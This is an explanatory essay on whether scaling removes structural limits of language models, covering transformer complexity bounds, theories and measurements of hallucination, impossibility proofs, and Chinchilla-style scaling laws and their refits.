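# Whether scaling removes the structural limits of AI systems, and how to measure capability beyond benchmarks

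## Scaling, benchmarks and structural limits: what is being asked

Scaling an AI system means trying to improve it by increasing its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Much of the progress in today's chatbots and coding assistants came from scaling. These systems still fail in ways that seem strange given what they can do, and researchers disagree about whether further scaling will remove those failures or whether some of them come from how the systems are designed. Companies' views on this question affect whether they spend large sums on data centres or on research into other designs.

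The dispute is hard to settle because people use "scaling" to mean different things, and because the evidence they cite first, a higher test score, can be explained in several ways.

### How developers train a language model, and what grows

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. Given any stretch of text, such a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and compare its probabilities with the tokens that actually followed. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right one. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, in the direction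 that lowers the average penalty. Current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer.

A model's perplexity is e raised to the power of its average penalty. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently disclosed how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has improved over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Pre-training directly lowers perplexity, but lower perplexity does not necessarily mean fewer of the failures that people care about.

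A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve problems. Developers therefore add a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward may come from human or AI judges, or from a program that checks the answer, as is possible in mathematics and coding. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developers then freeze the parameters, so what a user later tells the model may affect the conversation but does not change them.

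Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight each position in the text should give to each earlier token, and combines information from those tokens using these weights. A small network then processes the result. The number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of sequential steps to produce a token however hard the question is. Several arguments about structural limits start from that fact. Writing out intermediate text before the answer partly overcomes this limit, because each extra token adds another pass through the stack.

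Developers scale such a model by increasing the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which also increases the computation required. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and doubling both quantities would quadruple that number.

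A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bugs from open-source software projects. A bug counts as fixed when the system's fix passes the associated tests, and the score is the share of bugs fixed. Such a score describes one model on one set of tasks, with a particular harness (the software around the model, including its prompts and tools) and a particular limit on time and tokens. People infer capability, meaning what a system can do across a range of tasks and conditions, from such scores rather than observing it directly.

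### Two meanings of scaling

In the narrow sense, scaling means increasing a model's parameter count, training data and training compute while keeping its design and training method fixed. In the broad sense, it means any increase in computation, including computation used for reinforcement learning or while the model is answering.

The difference became important in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes how such models use extra computation when answering to produce a chain of thought. In this intermediate text, the model can break a task down, correct mistakes and change its approach.

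Reasoning models are an example of scaling in the broad sense, because they use more computation to produce better answers. In the narrow sense, they are a structural change. The underlying transformer may be the same, but developers have trained it to produce a correct final answer rather than to predict the next token accurately, and it now takes more steps to reach an answer. If a reasoning model solves many-step problems that an ordinary model of the same size fails, one observer may say that scaling has removed the limit, and another that scaling failed and a new method succeeded, even though they may agree on all the facts.

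MIRI also quantifies the step. On three benchmarks of science and mathematics questions, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Both observers can use that figure. The change of method improved results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, which is a large gain. But the comparison also implies that scaling alone would have overcome the weakness on those three tests, given ten times the compute.

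Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on the economics of AI, argues that reinforcement learning is approaching its limits and that the only way left to scale is extra computation at answering time. In his view, this gives a model longer to work without making each step smarter, and it adds a cost to every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts the short-run cost but disputes that it will last, because the price of reaching any given level of capability drops rapidly. That seems a good answer on cost, but it doesn't address Ord's point that extra computation doesn't make each step smarter.

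### What makes a limit structural

A structural limit is a failure that narrow scaling does not remove, or reduces too slowly to matter, because the failure comes from the system's design, training objective or way of learning.

The definition includes "too slowly to matter" because few failures are absolute. If each tenfold increase in compute removed a tenth of the remaining errors, halving the errors would take between six and seven such increases, or nearly four million times the compute. Errors would keep falling as compute grew, but nobody will ever scale that far.

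The cause of a failure matters as much as whether it persists with scale. AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they read analog clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). The clock result may reflect a deep defect, but training images with too few varied clock faces would produce the same score, and more data of the right kind would fix that. Identifying the cause therefore takes more evidence than the score alone.

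A structural limit is also specific to a particular design. If a later system with a different design does not fail in the same way, the claim about the earlier system may still have been correct.

It is no safer to infer from a higher benchmark score that scaling has removed a limit. The gain is a reason to investigate that claim, but it cannot settle it. If 5 percent of a benchmark's items depend on the weakness in question, a system can climb from 60 to 95 percent without solving any of them. The training data may have contained the test items or close variants of them (contamination), so that the system reproduces a solution it has already met. The testers may have used a better harness or allowed more tokens. Even if the weakness has gone, the developers may also have changed the training method for that release, in which case the gain does not show how much size contributed.

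### Who expects what from scale

The classic argument for scale is the "Bitter Lesson" of Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning: general methods that use large amounts of computation usually beat attempts to build human thinking in by hand. *Transformer* describes the kind of project he had in mind. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any expertise the doctors could not put into words. Networks that learn from examples do not need anyone to spell out the rules, and they improve as computers do. This is a strong argument against hand-built intelligence, but a much weaker one for any particular learning method. A critic of language models could accept all of it and still favour a different network trained in a different way.

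Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is prominent among those who expect the present path of larger models and more data, with reinforcement learning on top, to go most of the way. Their main reason is that scaling has kept working. Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will stop soon; language models might even reach human-level generality before any rival design is ready. Amodei's recent essay on pacing the frontier, which Zvi discusses in *AI #197*, fits this expectation, since he would have less reason to set out what AI legislation should contain if he thought the method was about to stall. But the recent part of the record includes reasoning models, which count as scaling only in the broad sense, so it cannot show what larger models and more data alone would have achieved.

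Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the enthusiasm for scale with AlexNet, his 2012 work on image recognition. He now divides the field's history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and argues that, with scale already so large, the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubts that scaling up the same methods is still the best use of those computers.

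Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He objects to what the models learn to predict. A language model predicts raw data, word by word, whereas LeCun wants a system that compresses what it observes into an abstract state and predicts that, which is the basis of a so-called world model. A related complaint is that machines need too much experience to learn. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver in Florida must log with the more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones, behind Waymo's self-driving cars. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. A system that needs a lot of data can also still become good at a task where data are plentiful.

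In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats an argument he has made since at least 2022, that scaling will not produce artificial general intelligence and the field needs new architectures. He now cites a 2026 remark by Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The remark falls short of the concession in the title, because Altman could expect a better architecture and still think the present one would reach general intelligence, only later or at greater cost. Marcus also counts Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and a delayed model at Meta as signs of lost faith in pure scaling, but either could just as well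 reflect problems within one company.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts every five years, offers a more deliberate assessment. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the twelve-person panel. According to the report's first takeaway, listed in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years, and constraints on data and compute are now shifting the frontier towards reasoning and computation at answering time. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new high-quality data are running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It adds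 that the panel now expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

These are limits of supply. They differ from structural limits, which would remain even with unlimited compute and text. If the data run out, narrow scaling stops, whether or not more of it would have removed the remaining failures.

The 2021 report in the AI100 series said that AI was unlikely to develop common-sense reasoning. Language models then proved this wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article, though whether they did depends on what one accepts as common sense. Wooldridge has since given a talk on why, in the words of Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), "the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go".

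Sceptics also have to account for how quickly AI systems improved on hard tests in 2025 and 2026. The Decoder reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a year. In late November 2026, Zvi wrote in his newsletter that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This is a large claim, and the newsletter is a second-hand source for it. Neither result shows how much of the progress came from scale.

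The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Amodei's path includes reinforcement learning, the AI100 panel looks to better algorithms, and Sutskever wants large computers. None of them defends narrow scaling alone. They disagree about whether new training on top of the same transformer is enough, or whether the field has to replace the transformer itself or stop freezing models after training.

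### The order of the checks

A claim that scaling has removed a limit, or never will, is easier to judge in stages. The simplest checks come first, because if a model improved by memorizing test answers, there is no need for a theory of architecture to explain the gain.

1. Establish what kind of limit the claim concerns, and whether anyone has proved it or only observed it.
2. Compare models of different sizes and see whether the error shrinks, and how fast.
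3. Rule out familiarity with the test as the source of a higher score.
4. Separate the model from the conditions of the test, which can move a score a long way, as they have on the ARC-AGI puzzles.
5. Infer a capability from many scores and not from one.
6. Measure reliability, and the length of task that a system can complete (its time horizon), alongside average success.
7. Look at performance on real work.
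8. Where a failure remains, consider changes to how the system computes, such as recurrence, search, tools or world models, and to how it learns after training.
9. Test whether such a change achieves more than the same extra compute would have achieved without it.

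## Establish what kind of limit is claimed and what has been proved

A claim that scaling cannot fix some failure may be about the system's design, its training, how people set it up for use, or the test that exposed the failure. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

| Where the limit lies | What the claim amounts to | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | No setting of the parameters lets this design solve the task | A proof whose assumptions fit the system in use. Without one, errors that grow with the number of dependent steps and vanish when the model may write the steps out |
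| Learning | The design could solve the task, but its data and training objective do not lead it there | Success by the same design after training on other data or with another reward |
| Set-up | The system lacks information when it answers, because its parameters are frozen or earlier text has dropped out of its context | Success once a tester puts the missing information in the prompt |
| The test | The model can do the task, but the wording or scoring hides it | A changed score after testers repair or reword the questions and leave the model alone |

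The test and the set-up are the easiest to check, since neither check involves training a new model. If a model gets last week's election result wrong but answers correctly when given a news article, the limit was in the set-up. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, checks for effects of wording in version 2 of its Decision Index. The company alters 120 questions by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating a yes/no question, and measures how consistent the model's probabilities remain. A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered has a different weakness from the one the question was written to detect.

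Separating computation from learning is harder. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K, so it has no direct access to the letters and must have learned which ones each token contains. Counting itself is well within a transformer's abilities. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out in its chain of thought and reliably gets 1. A theorem roughly establishes the limits of what transformers can do.

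### What a transformer can compute

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that transformers which answer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰.

TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by circuits, which are logic gates wired together without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth solve it for inputs of every length, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. All of these except NOT gates may take any number of inputs.

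A transformer fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from all positions at once, and majority gates can simulate that sum. A longer input therefore makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper.

Addition, multiplication, sorting and counting are all in TC⁰. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles, each of which can put the cups in any order, probably is not. Nobody has proved this, but it would follow from a conjecture most complexity theorists believe, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length.

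The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, that arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with input length, and that the model produces its answer in a single pass. Under those assumptions, scale does not remove the limit. A model with more layers may follow the cups for longer, but if the conjecture is true, it will still fail on some longer series of shuffles.

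The assumption of a single pass does not hold for reasoning models. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal analyse transformers that write intermediate tokens and read them back. If the number of these tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can solve only slightly more problems. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly idealised transformer can follow any process with a fixed, finite number of states. Shuffling the five cups is such a process, since they have only 120 possible orders. With a polynomial number of tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

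It is easy to see how this works with the cups. After every shuffle the model writes down the current order. To find the next order it needs only the one it has just written and the next shuffle, which is a small lookup however many shuffles came before. The number of steps can now grow with the problem, so the TC⁰ bound does not apply to a reasoning model, or even to an ordinary chat model that a user has told to show its working. (A design that runs the same layers more times on longer inputs escapes it too.)

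This result shows that some setting of the parameters works, but not that training will find it. The chain must keep growing with the problem, so if a tester caps the number of tokens, the old bound applies again to inputs that need more. A single wrong step can also make every later step wrong. So when a reasoning model with enough tokens loses track of the cups, the cause is probably what it learned, and the TC⁰ bound doesn't explain the failure.

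### What training can teach

Kalai and colleagues study hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. They ask how often a model would produce them after pre-training if its training data contained no errors.

Their method is to compare writing true statements with the simpler job of recognising them. Take a mix of statements, half drawn from the true training distribution and half picked at random from the possible falsehoods, and try to label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do the labelling. If there are |E| possible falsehoods, call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of the mix that this procedure mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model generates a falsehood when it writes freely. Then

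err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the true distribution gives to them.

The bound follows from counting the two kinds of labelling mistake. The procedure accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of falsehoods it accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates a falsehood. It rejects a true statement when the model gives that statement a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as the true distribution does. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and falsehoods must make up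 the rest. The bound includes a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake concerns half of the mix. If the procedure mislabels 10 percent of the mix and falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, a calibrated model will generate falsehoods at least nearly 20 percent of the time.

Pre-training tends to make δ small. Suppose the probabilities of all statements above the threshold were multiplied by a common factor, and all probabilities were then rescaled to sum to 1. If this lowered the average penalty, gradient descent could still improve the model by making the same change, and δ equals the rate of that improvement. The argument does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time.

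How large the error is depends on the facts. Some follow no pattern: nothing in a stranger's name gives away her birthday. For such facts Kalai and colleagues look at the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of the butterflies in a collector's net is the only one of its species there, the next catch has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species the collector has not yet met. In the same way, facts that occur once indicate how many the training data missed. With at least 99 percent probability,

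err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20 percent of birthday facts occur once, a base model (one fresh from pre-training) should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. With N at 100 million and perfect calibration, the formula gives 18 percent. With only a million examples the correction is much larger and the guarantee drops to about 8 percent.

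This bound holds for any learning algorithm, so adding parameters does not lower it. Adding text can lower it, because some facts that had appeared only once are repeated, but the new text also introduces people who are each mentioned only once.

The theory relies on assumptions about what is true. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors. In an earlier framework, Kalai and Santosh Vempala define a fact as whatever the document distribution contains, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. A model trained on Wikipedia would then count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true.

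Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a stored list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their bound implies that a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated as a model of text, but developers may be quite willing to accept that. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. The limit therefore comes from the pre-training objective. More of the same pre-training reduces it slowly at best, but training with a different objective can remove it.

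### Why models go on guessing

Later training has not removed it so far, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 30 percent chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. The guess is worth 0.3 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the same guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and "I don't know", still worth 0, is the better reply. In general a guess pays only if its chance of being right exceeds t. (The paper gives the deduction for t = 0.75 as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

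"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine of them, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, give no credit for "I don't know". Only WildBench gives some. The paper argues that adding another hallucination test would not help much while the tests that dominate the leaderboards reward guessing. Search does not solve the problem either, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing.

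They want the question to state the threshold t because a single policy is then always optimal: answer when the chance of being right is above t, and otherwise abstain. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model does best at every level of caution.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that guessing raises scores. How much that incentive contributes to hallucination in real products is an empirical question, and the paper does not test it by training a model under both kinds of grading and comparing the results.

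### Proofs that no model can avoid error

Other papers argue that no amount of scaling or change in training will eliminate hallucination. *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this case, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) builds on it and adds further arguments.

The central proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from Cantor's work on infinite sets. It lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. It then defines a "ground truth" that differs from h₀'s answer on s₀, from h₁'s answer on s₁, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one input.

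For any list of models, the proof constructs a possible set of facts about which each model errs somewhere. The actual facts were not chosen to contradict the models, so the proof does not show that every model must err about them. The proof uses nothing specific to language models, so it applies to every program that a computer can run, and to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. It also applies to models with tools such as a search engine, since the list can include them. A model can avoid false answers by abstaining, provided that "I don't know" does not count as one.

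Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model errs on infinitely many inputs. Their printed proof fails because it matches input k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so it establishes only one error per model. A simple repair is to take the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on, which matches each model with infinitely many inputs. The objection about the choice of truth also applies to the repaired proof.

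They also appeal to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Its correct answers were not invented for the proof. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gets every case right, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would produce an algorithm that solves the halting problem. The same limit applies to any other computer, and no one has shown that people can do better.

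But the proof applies only to a system that must answer yes or no. A system will never give a wrong answer if it runs the program for an hour, then answers "it halts" if the program has halted and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues say that users naturally ask halting questions, for example whether a loop will terminate. Turing proved that no single method can answer that question for every loop, but programmers answer it for particular loops every day.

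Their capacity argument is closer to everyday failures. A model whose complete description takes c bits can match at most about 2^c different functions. There are far more possible tables of facts than that, so the model must get entries wrong for some tables. Brains and hard disks are finite too, and again, answering "I don't know" avoids the false answer. Unlike in the other proofs, scale can help here, because more parameters raise c. Giving the model a database to consult also raises the capacity of the whole system, probably at much lower cost.

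Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls the results of Xu and of Mohsin existence proofs: they show that failure must occur but not how much of it to expect on a given task. He proposes a ceiling on reliability,

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

where X is the prompt and Y the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output in bits, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. If eight outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A prompt that narrows them down to two leaves 1 bit, so R* is 2/3. No model can exceed this ceiling, because processing a prompt cannot create information about the output that the prompt does not contain. A human expert who saw only the prompt would be no better placed.

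Majumdar splits the shortfall into a part that more context could remove and a part that nothing can remove, because the right output depends on taste. Retrieving documents, using tools or asking the user what they meant can remove the first part. The ceiling is 1 for formal proofs and fully specified programs, so the theorem sets no limit on them. Abstaining does not raise the ceiling, but it lets a model avoid a false statement when the prompt gives too little information.

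The theorem assumes that whatever the prompt leaves out is unavailable to the model. This is reasonable for a user's unstated preferences but much less so for factual questions. Majumdar counts world knowledge missing from the prompt as absent context, but the model may have learned it in training.

Majumdar also reports that the best scores on most of the writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while scores on the mathematics benchmarks have levelled off, where they have done so, near the maximum. This fits the theory, although the leading models might also stall together because their developers train them in similar ways.

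*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) offers an extrapolation, not a proof. It starts from power laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a model's average penalty, or loss, falls as a small power of its size, data or compute. Coveney and Succi treat the loss as an error rate and use an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous. At that exponent, cutting error tenfold takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, has an exponent of 1/2 and needs only a hundred times the resources for the same cut. Despite the paper's title, its argument does not require improvement to stop at some point. The exponents are positive, so error keeps falling, but Coveney and Succi argue that it falls too slowly to be useful in science.

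This argument comes closest of all these to meeting the definition of a structural limit, because it concerns one type of system rather than computation in general. The same exponent does not apply to Monte Carlo programs, and there is no reason to think it applies to people. A language model can also run such a program and report its more accurate result. The calculation does not include abstention.

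The calculation's weak point is its inference from loss to error. Coveney and Succi concede that the two are not equivalent, since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm. Some loss also comes from choices no reader could predict, such as whether a writer uses "big" or "large". The calculation leaves out reasoning models, so it cannot show that today's leading systems are limited to the same curve.

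They also cite Calude and Longo's result that large data sets contain spurious correlations simply because of their size. This problem would also affect a human analyst of the same data.

### How often models are wrong in late 2026

The proofs give no error rate for a real model on real questions, so that rate has to be measured. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark for this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. Its main score, which runs from −100 to +100, is in effect the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones would score 0.

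The deduction for a wrong answer is 1 point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' notation. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average, while one with a 60 percent chance gains 0.2.

At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Somewhat later, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best score, 13, and only five models scored above 0. Gemini answered 54 percent of the questions correctly, but it had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini therefore answered about 40 of every 100 questions incorrectly and rarely declined to answer.

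At the start of November 2026, the best scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy for models, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so easier questions do not explain the rise in scores.

The leading models reached their scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which is roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which implies that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and only 5 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but it is not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48 percent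 of the questions correctly.

How much a model knows and how well it refrains from guessing probably have different causes. In 2025 Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4, then first in accuracy, might owe its lead to its size (3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk), and that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which knowledge of arbitrary facts comes from the data and the tendency to guess comes from the training objective. The fall from 88 to 11 percent between two Google models also fits, though Google presumably changed many things between them. It at least suggests that the guessing seen in late 2025 was not a fixed property of large language models.

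Grading has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' Decision Index v2, published in November 2026, scores each question from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, and the model's confidence affects the score within each half. The index's multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam now includes an option to decline to answer, worded in ten different ways.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 percent of the weight in its more general Intelligence Index v5, and avoiding hallucination 5 percent. Guessing can lower a model's score even though accuracy carries twice the weight. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 360. Its hallucination rate is 40/400, or 10 percent, and if the index counts one minus that rate, the model earns 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.9 = 10.5 points. If it guesses at 100 of the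 questions it had declined and gets 30 right, it has 630 right and 110 wrong. Its hallucination rate rises to 110/370, or about 30 percent, and its total falls to 9.8. The total falls because the hallucination rate counts only the questions that the model did not get right, so the wrong guesses raise it sharply.

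## Read the scaling curve: does the error shrink, and how fast?

If no proof settles whether scale can remove a failure, the next step is to compare the error across models of different sizes. Researchers have done this most carefully for loss, the average penalty per token. The curves for tasks that people care about are much less regular.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. A short formula describes the final losses:

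L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because some of a writer's choices are unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from their runs and then tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla. This model used as much compute as the earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

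The exponents determine how fast the error shrinks. With α = 0.34, each halving of the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and cutting the term to a tenth takes about 870 times as many. That is slow, but much faster than in Coveney and Succi's calculation, where a tenfold cut took ten billion times the resources. Their exponent of 0.1 describes the whole loss, whereas α describes only one part of the loss above E.

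But the original constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit, and rounding in the published exponents added further bias. The correction hardly changes α but raises β considerably. Halving the data term now takes 6.7 times the tokens instead of 11.4, so halving both terms takes about 49 times the compute instead of 88. The corrected fit also agrees with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while their own constants implied about 70.

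For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. Multiplying the compute by 49 would lower the loss by about 4 percent, and unlimited compute and data would lower it by only 8 percent.

This does not mean that such a model is within 8 percent of the best it could be, because E is a floor on prediction loss and the formula contains no limit on usefulness. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises its probability of getting that token right from 50 percent to nearly 100. The average loss falls by 0.69/1,000, or about 0.0007. That drop would be invisible on a plot, although the model has gone from unreliable to reliable at sums. A model that reached the floor would predict human writing as well as possible, but it would also reproduce the mistakes in that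 writing.

### How far the loss curve can guide a forecast

A formula that fits existing models may still predict larger ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described one set of the original runs well when fitted to the whole set. But when they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and predicted others with up to 50 times as much, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

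Very different constants can fit the same runs. A curve with a high floor and steep exponents can nearly match one with a low floor and shallow exponents over the measured range, then diverge from it at larger scales. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) extrapolated four published sets of runs to 300 times their largest compute. Among fits at least as good as the standard procedure's, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better fitting would narrow some of that range, because the standard procedure had missed the best fit by 2 to 180 percent. But on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed 75-fold in required compute. The measured runs therefore provide very little evidence for a claim about where the loss levels off two orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

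Small models can also mislead when developers try too few combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that they choose before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If developers give every size the same brief search, small models will tend to fall further short of their best, so scale will seem to help more than it does.

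### Why loss predicts task success poorly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which scores changed suddenly as models got larger. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ operations. If abilities appear like this, a score that has stayed at zero is weak evidence of a limit, because the next larger model might succeed.

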